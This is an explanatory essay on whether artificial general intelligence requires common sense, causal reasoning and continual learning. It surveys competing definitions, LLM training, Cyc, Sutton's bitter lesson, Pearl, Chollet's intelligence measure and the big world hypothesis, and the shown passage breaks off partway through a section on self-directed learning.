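# Whether artificial general intelligence requires common sense, causal reasoning and autonomous learning, and what the dispute means for forecasts

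## What "general intelligence" means and what it is said to require

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly the breadth of human ability, unlike programs that do one thing well, such as playing chess. People in the field disagree about whether anyone has built it yet. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Within days Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived". Others answered that essential abilities were still missing. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the announcement premature (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Toby Walsh, chief scientist of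 the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he expected people to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at" (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*).

Critics differ over what is missing, but they often cite common sense, an understanding of cause and effect, and the ability to learn unaided. Whether AGI requires these abilities depends on what "AGI" and "requires" mean, and a fair amount of the argument comes from people using one of those words differently without noticing.

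### Three families of definition

Almost from the start, the term AGI had two meanings, one based on substituting for people and another that emphasized learning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term to Mark Gubrud, who in 1997 applied it to systems usable in nearly any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Legg came up with it independently in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, where it meant systems that had some self-understanding and could learn to handle kinds of problems nobody had prepared them for.

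In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort current definitions of AGI into three groups. They want the field to give up AGI as a goal, but the grouping is useful even to readers who disagree with that.

One family of definitions is about economic value. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns something people care about and leaves open how a system gets the work done, but it is harder to apply than it looks. Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody could test it without an ever-growing list of jobs. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is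 artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, ask whether a system "outperforms" the people who hold a job if it could do the job but the law or common decency keeps it out. The charter's wording also doesn't exclude physical work such as plumbing, though some people read "work" as "cognitive work", which makes the bar a good deal lower.

Another family of definitions compares machines with people ability by ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The DeepMind Institute, which Legg helps to direct, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Definitions of this kind can measure the same abilities but require different levels of performance. Legg distinguishes two levels, as The Decoder reports in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance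 of "minimal AGI"*. "Minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while "full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects a gap of three to six years between them, so a forecast date for "AGI" is of little use unless the forecaster says which one they mean.

Goldfeder and colleagues object to this family's use of the word "general" at all, because humans are specialists. Evolution fitted people for a narrow range of tasks, and even Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, plays poorly compared with a cheap program. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, has replied that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain ever has enough of these. They are probably right, but this is mostly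 an argument against the name. Even if people are not general in any absolute sense, we can still ask when a machine will match their breadth.

The remaining family is about learning. François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and that what it can already do is weaker evidence. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before it was fashionable, has a similar complaint about current systems. He told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet.

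It matters whether general intelligence is defined by what a system can do or by what it can learn. An eighteen-year-old fresh from school can do very few jobs but could learn almost any of them. A machine that had mastered every existing trade but could never learn a new one would do better than the eighteen-year-old on a test of present performance and worse on a test of learning. Goldfeder and colleagues think definitions based on learning are easier to measure against, since one can time how fast a system adapts to a new task. But someone still has to choose the new tasks, so this does not entirely remove the problem they find in OpenAI's list of jobs.

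### Common sense, causal reasoning and autonomous learning

Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and situations that nearly all adults share and rarely state. For example, someone who hears that a friend brought a birthday cake home on a bicycle with no basket will wonder whether the cake was damaged, though nobody taught them a rule about cakes and bicycles. Some researchers use the term much more broadly. Bergmann and Downie report that Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models and a co-author of Goldfeder's paper, says these models lack common sense because they cannot think before acting, act in the physical world, keep lasting memories or plan at several levels of detail. A quiz on everyday knowledge would not test most of these abilities, so a high score would not show that a model has common sense as LeCun uses the term.

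Causal reasoning means working out what an action would change, or what would have happened if something had been different. This differs from knowing which things tend to occur together. People carrying umbrellas have wet shoes more often than people without them, but leaving an umbrella at home doesn't keep shoes dry. Causal reasoning also lets someone who has missed a train judge whether they would have caught it if they had skipped their second coffee.

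Autonomous learning means gaining new knowledge or skills without people choosing the data, the goals or the moment of training. For example, a guest alone in a rented flat with an unfamiliar shower turns the knobs, gets scalded once, and can work it by the second morning. Nobody else set the lesson or decided when it was over, and the guest keeps the new skill without losing older ones, such as making tea. Researchers who want this ability in machines call it continual learning, which means that a system keeps learning after release without losing older abilities.

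The guest in the flat is using all three abilities at once, which is one reason they are hard to test separately. They also fit unevenly into researchers' lists of abilities. Burnell and colleagues, for example, divide cognition into ten faculties, with headings for learning, memory and reasoning but none for common sense or causal reasoning.

### How a large language model works

Nearly every system in this dispute, including Astra, is built around a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the process of setting these weights.

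Developers begin with random weights and a huge amount of text. At each point in the text, the network gives a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every token, which can be a word or a piece of one). The training program takes the probability *p* that the network gave to the actual next word and computes the error as −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls toward zero. The program then moves each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and it repeats this over trillions of words.

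Training a network only to predict text pushes it toward some everyday knowledge, because it makes a smaller error if it favours "melted" over "froze" after "She left the ice cream in the sun, so it". Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, goes further. He told Musser that predicting text takes so much knowledge of the world that a machine that masters language could go on to learn everything else. Musser points out that humans do not work this way, since people with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics or play chess. But this evidence is about brains, and it does not show how a network that acquired its abilities through text works.

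After this stage, a network is good at continuing documents but not reliably good at doing what someone asks. Developers therefore train it further, often on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model attempts a task many times, and each attempt gets a score. Tests score computer programs, a checker scores mathematical answers, and a human rater or another model scores conversations. The training program then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to write out the correct steps, and the model can arrive at methods that no person showed it. Bergmann and Downie describe language models as limited to functions close to next-word prediction, which fits the first stage of training much better than the finished product. Still, reinforcement learning as laboratories practise it is not autonomous learning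 in the sense above, because people, or software that people set up, choose the tasks and the scoring and decide when to stop.

Developers normally freeze a model's weights at release, so the weights stay the same even after millions of conversations. Hassabis has named this as one of the main gaps in current systems, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's CEO said there are still 3 areas where AGI systems can't*.

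A released model can nonetheless adapt within a session. The network produces each new token from the context, a single text containing the user's messages, any documents and the model's own output so far. If a user explains that a "blue" file in her office is one waiting for a signature, the model can use the word correctly for the rest of the session. This is called in-context learning, and it changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. The next session starts from the same weights, and the model no longer has the user's explanation unless it was saved.

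That something is usually part of the harness, the software around a model that feeds it observations, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. A harness can, for example, save notes to a file and put them back into the context the next day. The choice of harness can make a large difference to a score. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzle games, scored Astra at 63% with one harness and 99% with another, according to a post reproduced in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). Burnell and colleagues recommend judging the system as a whole, including its built-in tools, but they admit that this has an awkward consequence, a bit like deciding that a person has become more intelligent because someone gave them a calculator.

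### Three senses of "requires"

"AGI requires X" can be any of three claims:

- A requirement by definition: X is part of what the word AGI means, so a system without X does not count.
- A requirement in practice: no system could do what AGI is supposed to do without X.
- A requirement of design: developers must put X in deliberately, as a component or a training method, because it will not arise by itself.

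Continual learning shows how far apart these are.

Bergmann and Downie make continued learning part of the definition of AGI when they write that a "true AGI" would learn from new experiences in real time. On that view, a system that stops learning at release is not AGI, however much it can do. No experiment could refute this, because it is a choice about what a word means. Critics can only argue that the definition is bad, for instance because it excludes systems that would change the world just as much.

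Someone who thinks continual learning is a requirement in practice is predicting that a system without it cannot do certain jobs as well as a person. For example, a bookkeeper learns over a year with a firm which clients pay late, whose invoices need a second look and what the owner means by "soon". The prediction is that a system with frozen weights and a file of notes cannot come to do this job as well as the bookkeeper does. Burnell and colleagues claim more generally that a system with a significant weakness in any of their ten faculties will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. Failing at some tasks rules a system out if AGI must match every human ability, but not necessarily if AGI only has to outperform people at most paid work.

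The design claim is that more training on prediction and reward will not produce continual learning, and that somebody has to invent a way to update the weights during use without damaging older skills. One reply is that longer contexts and better note-taking might be enough, and ordinary training improves both. The claim would fail if continual learning appeared in a system that nobody had designed for it. Goldfeder and colleagues make a design argument about adaptability in general. They think it requires strong built-in assumptions about the world, and they recommend combining self-supervised learning, in which the answers come from the data itself, with world models, which predict how a situation will develop. LLMs already use self-supervised learning, since they train by predicting the next word in a text. The world model would be new, unless LLMs already contain one.

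People can hold these claims in almost any combination. A researcher might be sure that no system will replace the bookkeeper without continual learning, and also expect continual learning to arrive with no special effort. An argument goes wrong when its meaning shifts partway through, as in "AGI requires continual learning, LLMs have frozen weights, therefore LLMs can never be AGI." The first premise may be true by definition, but the conclusion follows only if notes in a file do not count as learning, which needs a separate argument. Burnell and colleagues judge a system by what it accomplishes, not how it does so, and would presumably count the notes as learning if the performance held up.

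### Agreeing on the facts and disagreeing about AGI

Suppose a system does most office jobs better than the people who now hold them, but needs a thousand times as much practice as a person to get good at an unfamiliar game and keeps nothing between sessions except its notes. Two people have tested it together for a year and agree on every result. One judges it by economic value, taking "work" to mean office work, and says it is AGI. The other judges it by how efficiently it learns and says it is not. Further testing will not settle their disagreement, because neither is mistaken about the system.

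Real disputes come close to this. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas treats breadth and skill as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first language models were general but barely articulate. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied, in a paper Bergmann and Downie summarise, that breadth is not enough and that a model whose code is unreliable does not yet perform well enough to qualify. The two sides could agree on how often the code failed and still disagree about whether the models were AGI.

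The dispute of September 2026 is partly of this kind. OpenAI has used two definitions of AGI, the one in its charter and "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". When a reporter asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which is hard to test a model against (press report quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

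The September dispute is also about what Astra can do. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report of Legg's interview with the *Financial Times*, says he also thinks Astra falls short of OpenAI's own definition. That is a claim about how much valuable work Astra can do, which could in principle be measured. How much Walsh's example of the eight-year-old matters depends on the definition. The DeepMind Institute's definition covers every cognitive capability of the human brain, so one trivial failure would disprove the claim that Astra is AGI. Under OpenAI's charter, the same failure would hardly count unless somebody pays for the thing the child can do.

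## The view that causal and common-sense structure must be built in

Some researchers think that common sense and causal reasoning are requirements of design, which developers must put in deliberately. In outline, their argument is:

1. People generalise from a few examples because they hold structured models of objects, agents and causes. (This is a claim about minds.)
2. Training a system to predict patterns does not reliably produce such models. (This is a claim about learning.)
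3. So developers must supply the structure. (This is a claim about engineering.)

The engineering claim follows from the other two only if a machine needs models like ours to be generally intelligent and can't get them some other way, such as by exploring the world for itself.

### Why people learn quickly

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) defend the claim about minds in detail in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They distinguish pattern recognition, in which a learner finds features that help it predict a label or a reward, from model-building, in which a learner works out what causes the things it sees and can then use the model to explain them, plan, or imagine what might have happened instead. They think model-building is the core of human learning, and that it begins from "start-up software" present very early in life. By two months or so, infants expect objects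 to persist and not to pass through one another. They also come to expect other people to have goals and pursue them efficiently.

"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" uses Frostbite as its main example, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DQN, a neural network that learned from the pixels on the screen and the score, trained for about 924 hours and reached less than 10% of the score of a professional player who had practiced for about two hours. Later versions reached 83% and then 96% of the professional's score, but one of these was barely better than random play after its first two hours. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the professional within 20 minutes of practice. A person who knows the game can also switch goals immediately, for example to get the lowest possible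 score or to beat a friend by just a few points, while DQN would need retraining.

A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, because people come to the game with years of experience of similar problems and DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said this was another way of putting their point. But this difference in experience makes the example less useful against language models, which have already processed a great deal of text about ice, birds and video games. DQN's slow progress shows how much background knowledge helps, but it doesn't show how a machine has to get that knowledge.

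Lake and colleagues leave this open too. They say that their ingredients could be innate, built in or learned, and that their paper has little bearing on AI that isn't meant to work like a human mind. Some of their critics wanted a firmer answer. Nature versus nurture was one of the main disagreements in *Ingredients of intelligence* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2017), their reply to commentators. So although people often cite their work in support of building structure in, it supports the claim about minds much better than the claim about engineering.

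### Why learning from patterns seemed unlikely to be enough

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wanted programs that could learn from experience as effectively as people do. In *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959), he proposed starting with an "advice taker", a program that people could improve just by telling it things in a formal language. He defined a program as having common sense if it automatically deduces a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what people tell it and what it already knows.

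McCarthy started there because learning programs seemed limited to what their programmers had anticipated. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, for example, could improve the weights it gave to features of a position. But McCarthy saw no way for it to discover an abstract idea like "the opposition", which is about which side can force the other to give way. He thought that a program could learn an idea only if it could represent the idea simply, and that it therefore first had to be capable of being told the idea.

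He also saw two problems with neural networks. Very few of the possible networks do anything interesting, and a small, useful change in behaviour doesn't correspond to a simple change in the network. He compared this to mutating a set of blueprints, which would usually produce parts that don't meet.

This was a good objection to trying changes at random, but it is much weaker against modern training, which does not change the weights at random. Language models can now do a good deal of what McCarthy wanted from the advice taker, since a user can change their behavior by telling them something in plain English, without anyone having first given them a formal language.

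Douglas Lenat, who founded the Cyc project to write common sense down by hand, worried instead that a machine needed common sense to understand text and needed to understand text to acquire common sense. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", readers know that "they" means the police. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Lenat (1995) wrote in *CYC* that statistics about which words occur together could not settle such cases, but that a system could settle them easily if it knew a few things about police and demonstrators. He was too pessimistic about statistics, since language models routinely resolve pronouns like these and acquired the ability by predicting text.

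In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematical work on causation, argued that no amount of passive observation, however well analysed, is enough to tell a machine what an action would do. Suppose a shop wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. Its sales records include earlier days when the price was high, but perhaps the price was high on those days because a rival had run out of stock. More records of the same kind won't help. The shop has to run an experiment or bring in assumptions about what causes what, and Pearl concluded that learning machines need "the guidance of a model of reality". His argument applies only to learners that watch without acting. He notes that children learn the effects of actions by playing with things, and his argument does not rule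 out a machine doing the same.

### What "built in" can mean

Building structure in can mean writing rules by hand, giving a learner some innate concepts, or combining a neural network with a symbolic component, which stores explicit statements and reasons over them by rules, as in logic. These are very different engineering projects, so evidence against one may not count against the others.

In the 1980s, the most successful AI programs for specialised work were expert systems, which applied rules taken from human experts. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called them "brittle" because they were hard to extend beyond the situations their designers had in mind. Lenat started Cyc the same year to supply the missing common sense. His team wrote down facts so obvious that stating them to another adult would be insulting, such as "You have to be awake to eat". They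 also wrote a rule that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Lenat thought a million such rules would be enough for Cyc to start learning the rest by reading in the mid-1990s.

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) show how Cyc uses its rules. Suppose a person sees their daughter take her first step, and someone asks whether the person is smiling. The situation and the question must first be put into logic, as Cyc's rules are. The rule that people love their children, for example, becomes "for any *x* and *y*, if *x* is a person and *x* is a parent of *y*, then *x* loves *y*." Cyc then assumes that the person is *not* smiling and looks for a contradiction. A daughter is a child, so the person loves her. A first step is a significant accomplishment, people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something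 significant, and happy people smile. This contradicts the assumption, so Cyc answers yes and can give the whole chain of reasoning as its explanation. Each rule is true only by default, so the chain is a strong argument but not a proof.

The method has a serious drawback, because reasoning is extremely slow in a logic that can express whatever people say in English. Cyc's general-purpose reasoner timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the team eventually turned it off. Cyc now relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, including one for quadratic equations and another for balancing chemical equations.

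The learning that Lenat predicted never took off. Yuxi Liu's history of the project, which Tsai (2025) quotes in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts Cyc's final size at about 30 million assertions, after $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, and judges that it failed. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to the project's aims, suggests that other researchers ignored Cyc partly because it was a closed system. That may explain why outsiders didn't build on it, but not why the learning failed to take off inside Lenat's own company.

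**Innate concepts.** Developers could instead give a learner a few general expectations and let it learn the details. Lake and colleagues suggest that a network with something like a physics engine, the software that moves objects in a video game, could learn the game Frostbite faster and would cope better when a new object such as a bear appeared. They also mention evidence that a smaller starting point, a tendency to notice things that move other things, can help a learner arrive at the concept of an agent. Developers would have to write far less than for Cyc, but they would still have to choose the right expectations.

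**A symbolic component beside a network.** The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis are the best-known advocates of hybrid systems. According to Bakshi's *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), they argue that statistical pattern recognition is not enough to recombine knowledge in new situations as robustly as people do. Lenat and Marcus describe a possible hybrid of Cyc and a language model. Cyc could check the model's claims, draw further conclusions from a conversation, and give the reasons for an answer. It could also generate training text about things too obvious for anyone to write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe. The language model could translate English into Cyc's formal language, which would save a great deal of manual work. In an early attempt, Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue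 object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked nearly right, but it represented the date as the one doing the touching.

The demands of this proposal depend on what counts as a hybrid. Lenat and Marcus want one that includes explicit knowledge of everyday life and reasoning that a person can inspect step by step. They also say that connecting ChatGPT to WolframAlpha, a system that computes answers from curated data, is somewhat in the same spirit. If that were enough, any language model with a calculator would be a hybrid and the requirement would be easy to meet.

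### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the main argument against this view in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He described a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which satisfies them and helps in the short run, but progress later levels off. The breakthrough then comes from general methods that use more computation instead of built-in knowledge. These methods keep improving because computation keeps getting cheaper.

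Sutton's clearest example is chess. Most computer chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, combined with learning by self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and cylinders in images. Sutton advised researchers to build in only methods for discovering structure, and to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects and agents. This conflicts with the proposal by Lake and colleagues, whose start-up software included knowledge of objects and agents.

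The lesson counts strongly against Cyc. Its team adds a new specialised reasoner whenever the system is too slow, which is just what Sutton warns against, and language models have since covered far more everyday knowledge with hardly any hand-written rules. The lesson counts less against innate concepts. Sutton himself notes that vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image, so that whatever the network learns about an edge in one corner also works in the others. This human assumption about images helped. His disagreement with Lake and colleagues is therefore partly about how much to build in and how specific it should be. The lesson also doesn't affect the claim about minds, since children might well have innate physics even if machines can do without it.

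Defenders of built-in structure have several answers. Pearl's argument, published a year before Sutton's essay, implies that cheaper computation cannot help when the data lack the information needed to answer a question. Chess and Go don't test Pearl's claim, because a program playing against itself can try any legal move and observe the result. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, similarly argues that progress toward AGI is limited by theory, not by data or scale.

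Bakshi, a lawyer who writes about AGI, responds to Sutton by name. He accepts that models improve predictably as they grow, but denies that higher benchmark scores show that a system has met the structural requirements for general intelligence, because the benchmarks don't test for all of them. This objection is fair, but a critic could make it about any score. To his credit, Bakshi also makes five predictions and states what result would refute each one.

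Lenat and Marcus judge AI by whether it can be trusted, and for them being right most of the time is not enough where mistakes have serious consequences. A chess program only has to win, but a doctor may need to know where a recommendation came from. This is a good reason to want systems like Cyc in hospitals, but a weaker reason to think AGI requires them, because Lenat and Marcus admit that the explanations they ask for go beyond what people usually expect of one another.

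### What defenders now concede

Pearl has made the most important concession. After trying ChatGPT, he told Mackenzie (*Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, 2023) that he had to "reconsider [his] proof". He had assumed that training data would be records of events, but text also contains what people have written about causes, which a program can use without observing the events. With some prompting, ChatGPT correctly answered that a prisoner facing two riflemen would still have died if one of them had not fired.

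Pearl still thought that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own, and he predicted that it would have to start from scratch on an inoculation problem with the same structure. He said people differ from it because they are born with a causal template and keep updating it. In a later interview, summarised in Briglia's *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, he called the output of language models a "salad of rumors" and distinguished between learning causes from data alone and taking causal models from what people have written. This is a much narrower claim than his 2018 one. Under it, a machine could learn to answer a great many causal questions from text, and the remaining doubt is about questions whose answers nobody has written down in any form.

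In *Doug Lenat 1950 2023*, Marcus conceded that nobody would use Cyc as a drop-in replacement for language models, but wrote that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done". Lenat and Marcus had already admitted that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough, and that chatbots were faster and better at language. Wu and Yu (2025) argue that the idea of giving machines an engine for causal inference is not obsolete, which is a weaker claim than that every machine needs one.

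Other recent versions of the view depend on how AGI is defined. Thomas defines it as a system that can create and improve explanatory knowledge without limit, and defines explanatory knowledge partly by its support for reasoning about actions and alternatives. These definitions make causal reasoning a requirement for AGI, but they don't settle whether ordinary training could produce it. Thomas argues that it could not.

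Yann LeCun also thinks that language models lack a proper model of the world, but he doesn't want anyone to write one by hand. As Brodsky reports in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun wants machines to learn how objects behave through their senses, for instance by watching video. Developers would supply a design suited to learning a world model, and the machine would learn the content from experience. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, didn't find the idea very new and pointed out that AI has used world models since the 1950s. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington thought it realistic to build machines that develop their own world models, but said that nobody yet knew how.

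## The view that intelligence must learn from its own experience

LeCun's proposal is part of a wider view that a system should learn from its own experience. Many who hold this view also think that intelligence *is* the ability to learn, and that knowledge and skills are only its products.

The best argument for this view starts from the fact that a skill is weak evidence of how it was acquired. Suppose two students get full marks in a Hungarian exam, one because she learned Hungarian and the other because he memorised last year's answers, which the examiners had reused. Their marks are the same, but a week in Budapest would show which of them knows the language. Most of what people want from a general intelligence is closer to managing that week, such as coping with a new job or a disease nobody has described. A stock of skills only covers problems that somebody foresaw.

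ARC Prize makes the same point about AI developers, who can "buy" skill with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge and so hide how badly a system generalises. The foundation therefore defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans, which makes efficient learning a requirement by definition.

But learning is harder to separate from knowledge than the exam makes it seem. An experienced doctor learns a new treatment quickly mostly because of what she already knows, so a measure of learning has to account for what the learner started with.

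### Chollet's measure

Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, as efficiency in acquiring new skills, tries to do this. It depends on three quantities:

- **Priors (P)**: how much of the information needed for a task the system has before it starts practising.
- **Experience (E)**: how much relevant information the practice offers. Information that the system fails to absorb counts again the next time it comes up, so a slow learner runs up a large total.
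- **Generalisation difficulty (GD)**: how far the test goes beyond the practice. It is 0 if the best solution to the practice problems also solves the test, and close to 1 if that solution hardly helps.

Chollet expresses each of these as a fraction of the information in the shortest program that solves the task. For one task and one level of skill, the core of the formula is GD / (P + E). The full formula also averages over tasks and possible courses of practice, and weights tasks by their value.

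Suppose two systems become equally good at an unfamiliar board game, one after an hour of practice and the other after a thousand hours. To use invented numbers, both start with a fifth of the information they need (P = 0.2), both face test positions that differ from their practice to the same degree (GD = 0.5), and each hour of play offers 0.3 units of relevant information. The fast learner scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1, and the slow learner scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 300), or about 0.0017. They would tie on a leaderboard, but on Chollet's measure the fast learner is about 600 times as intelligent at this task.

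Now suppose the fast learner's developers had written most of the strategy into it, so that P = 0.95 and it needed only ten minutes of practice (E = 0.05). It would learn six times faster than before, but its score would fall to 0.5 because most of its skill would come from its developers. If the test only repeated positions from practice, GD would be 0 and every system would score zero.

Nobody can calculate this score for a real system, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task. ARC Prize's puzzles are a practical substitute, designed to require little knowledge beyond what nearly everyone has. Bennett (2025) raises a deeper objection in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*. He thinks a score for software alone is subjective, because the length of a program depends on the machine that interprets it, and software affects the world only through hardware.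 Changing the interpreter shifts program lengths by at most a fixed amount, but for a small task that amount could be most of the total length.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, raises a different doubt. It accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether that is all we ordinarily mean by the word. The doubt seems justified, because an elderly mathematician who is slow to learn a new card game but still proves good theorems is surely intelligent.

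How much learning efficiency matters also depends on the task. A program can play a thousand hours of a board game in a few minutes, so one that needs a lot of practice might be just as useful as one that needs little. But it can't get a thousand years of practice at running a hospital. Learning efficiency is therefore most plausibly a practical requirement where experience is slow, expensive or dangerous to collect.

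### Why learning might never be finished

Chollet's measure allows for a system that learns a task efficiently and then stops learning. Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think stopping is a mistake because of what they call the big world hypothesis. In a talk summarised by the Canadian AI institute Amii (2023), Javed argued that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent (anything that observes and acts), so the agent is too small to represent the best way of behaving.

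If a courier worked in a city with a million addresses and her notebook had room for only fifty, no fixed list would serve her well. She would do better to write down the addresses in the district where she was working and erase them when she moved on. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) describe the general problem as taking in, keeping and discarding the right information.

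The argument that learning can never stop starts with an agent that can't hold a perfect solution and so has to use an approximation. The best approximation depends on the agent's current situation, which keeps changing even if the world does not. An agent that keeps updating will therefore do better than one that has settled on a fixed approximation.

More memory would help, but there are reasons to think that no agent could ever be big enough to model its whole world. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) points out that an agent is part of its own world, so a complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent, as big as the agent. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) expresses this idea mathematically. One of its examples is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid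 of cells that turn on or off according to the state of their eight neighbours. The grid can run any program, so it could run an agent, but the agent would occupy only a finite patch of the grid, however large it grew.

Lewandowski and colleagues then propose that such an agent should seek "interactivity", which is high when its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. They prove that an agent's size limits its interactivity, and in their experiments deep nonlinear networks (the broad class that includes LLMs) had trouble sustaining it. They also conclude that any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. But in the experiments they measure interactivity as the prediction error that an agent saves by continuing to learn, so an agent that stops scores zero by definition, which makes the conclusion less impressive.

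*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with Huh and colleagues' "platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that larger models tend to converge on the same representation of reality. If that is true, a large enough model might capture the process that generates its observations, and an agent trained inside such a model might need no further training for the real world. But the agent could still lack local facts, just as a courier who understood perfectly how cities work wouldn't know who had moved in last Tuesday.

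So the big world hypothesis is a good reason to think that a capable agent has to keep updating something, but it doesn't show that the agent has to update its weights. It could store new information elsewhere, as the courier does in her notebook. Nor does the hypothesis show that a system that stops learning would be bad at its job. Such a system could fall well short of the best possible behaviour and still do most office work better than people do.

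Sutton draws a stronger conclusion. "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, whose summary gives his estimate that LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. The estimate is an opinion, not a measurement, but it shows that he thinks LLMs contribute something. Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company Keen in July 2026 to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. He and Javed founded Oak Lab to do it.

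His design for such a system is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), all its components learn continually, and each weight has its own learning rate, which the system also learns. The agent sets its own exercises. In a July 2026 talk reported by 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, Sutton explained that the agent would learn a skill for bringing about each relevant feature of its situation. It could then plan in large steps, using whole skills instead of single movements.

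Sutton takes infants as his model. A baby examines a toy until it can learn nothing more from it, then gets bored and moves on. Sutton told 金 (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, that it would be transformative to give agents a measure of their own learning progress and reward them for that progress.

### Learning by watching, learning by acting, and choosing between them

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for a machine that directs its own learning. It also begins with a small child and a toy. The child may handle the toy at random, watch another child play with it, listen to an adult's instructions or daydream about it, and she switches between these on her own. In AI, by contrast, human experts collect the data, decide when a model should learn by prediction and when by reward, and check whether it is improving. Dupoux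 and colleagues propose a three-part machine that would do this work itself.

System A learns by observation. It predicts some part of its data from the rest and adjusts itself to reduce its error. The first stage of training an LLM works this way. Infants do something similar with faces. At six months they can tell individual monkeys apart as well as individual people, but by nine months they have specialised in people. System A handles huge amounts of data well and can find abstract patterns in it. On its own, though, it cannot decide what data it needs next, and it has difficulty distinguishing causes from correlations.

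System B learns by trying actions, observing the results, and adjusting its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase the total reward it expects, with later rewards counting for less. Children learn to walk largely in this way, because watching adults doesn't help much. System B can discover solutions that nobody has demonstrated, but it usually needs many attempts, and someone or something has to supply a reward.

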